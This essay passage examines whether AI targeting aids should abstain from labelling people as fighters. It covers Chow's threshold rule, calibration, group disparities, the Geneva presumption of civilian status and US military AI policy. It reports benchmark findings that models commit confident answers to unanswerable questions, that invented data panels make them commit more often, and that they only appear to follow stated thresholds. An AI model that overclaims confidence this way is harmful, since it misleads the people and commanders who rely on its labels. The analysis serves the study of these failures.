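*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 later models on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one detail, which made it wrong to act in one version. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight situations, with an average of 28%. Models that were good at completing tasks weren't noticeably better at stopping. Newer models may have improved, but the problem remains. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose an answer to 60% of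 legal questions that had no correct option, with an average stated confidence of 91% in those answers.

People are better than models at noticing when conflicts between sources can't be resolved. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that human annotators abstained on about 98% of the items with the most conflict, while no model abstained on more than 82%.

A professional-looking file can make a model more likely to commit. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models about unpredictable events such as whether a share price would rise. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a full panel of market indicators. In a related test, panels of invented numbers had about the same effect as real ones. The 54% overstates the problem, since most of those forecasts were close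 to fifty-fifty and only 7.5% of responses were confident calls. The models also varied widely, and four of the 12 never committed. But a threat file full of call counts and camera sightings resembles such a panel, and a long file isn't necessarily strong evidence. The models did better when they first had to judge whether the question was answerable. They called it unanswerable 90% of the time and then almost never gave a forecast.

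Telling a model what threshold to use is less reliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only above a stated probability. Adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then made almost no difference. A developer who saw only the 91% might think the models were following the threshold. The better design is to apply the threshold outside the model, in ordinary code that compares a calibrated probability with a fixed number. This still depends on the calibration data. At a 75% threshold, Moon found that an outside check calibrated on one set of questions did worse on another set than simply offering the models the option to abstain.

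### When the model abstains on the wrong people

Chow's rule assumes accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls knowing them exactly impossible in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. Double counting is especially harmful because it makes the software most confident about people whose clues overlap. At a base rate of 10%, multiplying Christo's four clues gives a probability of 96%, which exceeds a 90% threshold. If a brother explains most of the clues, the correct probability is 47%, and the system should have abstained.

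Some people are also unlike anyone in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) calls declining to label them novelty rejection, and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which is for people near the boundary between two classes. A model can give an unfamiliar person's label a 99% probability, so a high probability threshold won't screen these people out. A separate check has to compare the person with the training data. In Gaza, where war displaced nearly everyone and people constantly changed phones, a strict check would probably have made a model trained in peacetime abstain on most of the population.

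A higher bar can also reduce errors for most people but not for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that this is easy to overlook because average accuracy usually improves. Suppose that 10% of the labels on most people are wrong, but 60% of the labels on rescue workers are, because their calls resemble those of fighters. A higher bar might cut the error rate to 1% for most people and leave it at 60% for rescue workers. An auditor who looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the rescue workers' error rate. Testers therefore need to measure errors separately for groups such as rescue workers, journalists and soldiers' relatives.

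### Missed threats also kill

The strongest military objection concerns M, the harm from a missed threat. An army that waits for 99% certainty may let a bomber through. The team in Kabul had this risk in mind, three days after a bombing that killed well over 100 people. If a missed bomb would kill 110 people and a wrong strike would kill ten, and every life counts equally, the threshold for striking is 10/(10 + 110), or about 8%. A blanket requirement of 99% would be indefensible in that situation.

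But M should measure the expected loss if the military holds fire and takes the next best option, which is seldom to do nothing. If closing gates and searching cars would have stopped nine bombs in ten, the expected loss from not striking falls to 11 lives and the bar rises to 48%. Striking the wrong car also leaves the one with the bomb free to reach its target. And a low bar makes calibration more important, since an inflated estimate clears it easily. In the invented figures for Kabul, double counting gave a probability of 81%, while the correct probability was 7%, just below the 8% bar.

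The argument from urgency is weaker for people who pose no immediate threat. A junior militant at home may fight next month, but the army will often have other chances to find him and can collect more evidence in the meantime. The evidence required should depend on how immediate the threat is, and the danger of missing a car bomb should not be used to justify strikes on a list of 37,000 names.

### The presumption of civilian status

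Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Abstention fits this rule well, since a person the software declines to label is still considered a civilian. The treaty has 177 parties, but the United States isn't one of them.

*2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an Articles of War piece by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts of the US Military Academy, traces how the Pentagon came to adopt a presumption of civilian status after years of rejecting one. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon stated that customary law contained no such presumption. It argued that one would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The July 2023 revision reversed this position and told commanders to presume that people are protected "unless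 the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote added that this doesn't bring courtroom rules of evidence to the battlefield.

Nasu and Watts think the revision went too far. They argue that the treaty rule applies only in cases of doubt, whereas the Manual makes civilian status the starting point in all cases, which could make soldiers hesitate dangerously. Others doubt that much changed. Lawfare sets out the argument that the earlier Manual already came close to stating the presumption, and Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* discusses whether it adds anything to the existing duty to act in good faith on the available information. When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense stressed both a new section on verifying targets and commanders' freedom to act "at the speed of relevance".

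States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. According to Nasu and Watts, Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", and Norway weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Norway's approach is close to Chow's rule, because the acceptable doubt grows with the harm a miss would cause. None of these formulas gives a percentage, and neither did Obama's standard of "near certainty". A verbal standard is understandable for a soldier with seconds to decide, but software can't apply "substantial doubt" until somebody turns it into a number. Whoever sets a targeting aid's threshold is therefore interpreting the law, even if no lawyer is involved.

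The presumption differs from a base rate. In a district where 60% of the men are fighters, a Bayesian estimate for any man starts at a 60% probability that he is a fighter. Article 50(1) still protects each man while his status is in doubt, and living in the district is poor evidence about any particular man.

### What current rules require

No rule or proposal discussed here requires a targeting aid to abstain from labeling. Much of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what that term means. Rules on autonomous weapons usually don't cover software that leaves the final decision to a person.

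The international commitments on military AI are mostly voluntary. They include a 2023 political declaration, a 2025 declaration from Paris on human control, and the results of a series of summits on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises them for appealing to "responsibility" without saying what states must do. The briefing, written for informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. A moratorium goes much further than abstention, since it would stop the software from labelling anyone, however strong the evidence.

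Binding law already addresses part of the problem. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a faster system. This is a good answer to commanders who say they have no time to review deferred cases. However, these duties fall on people and states and don't specify how the software should behave. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise recommended training, practical guidance and possibly binding rules to strengthen human judgement.

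US policy has moved towards speed. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Without staff to investigate past strikes, an army can hardly find out whether its labels meet any standard. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, write that the backlash over civilian deaths may lead the Pentagon to restore some of the programme.

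The closest thing to mandatory abstention is a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require a source that doesn't use AI to confirm each AI-generated target. Commanders couldn't act on a label without that confirmation, but the software could still issue one on weak evidence.
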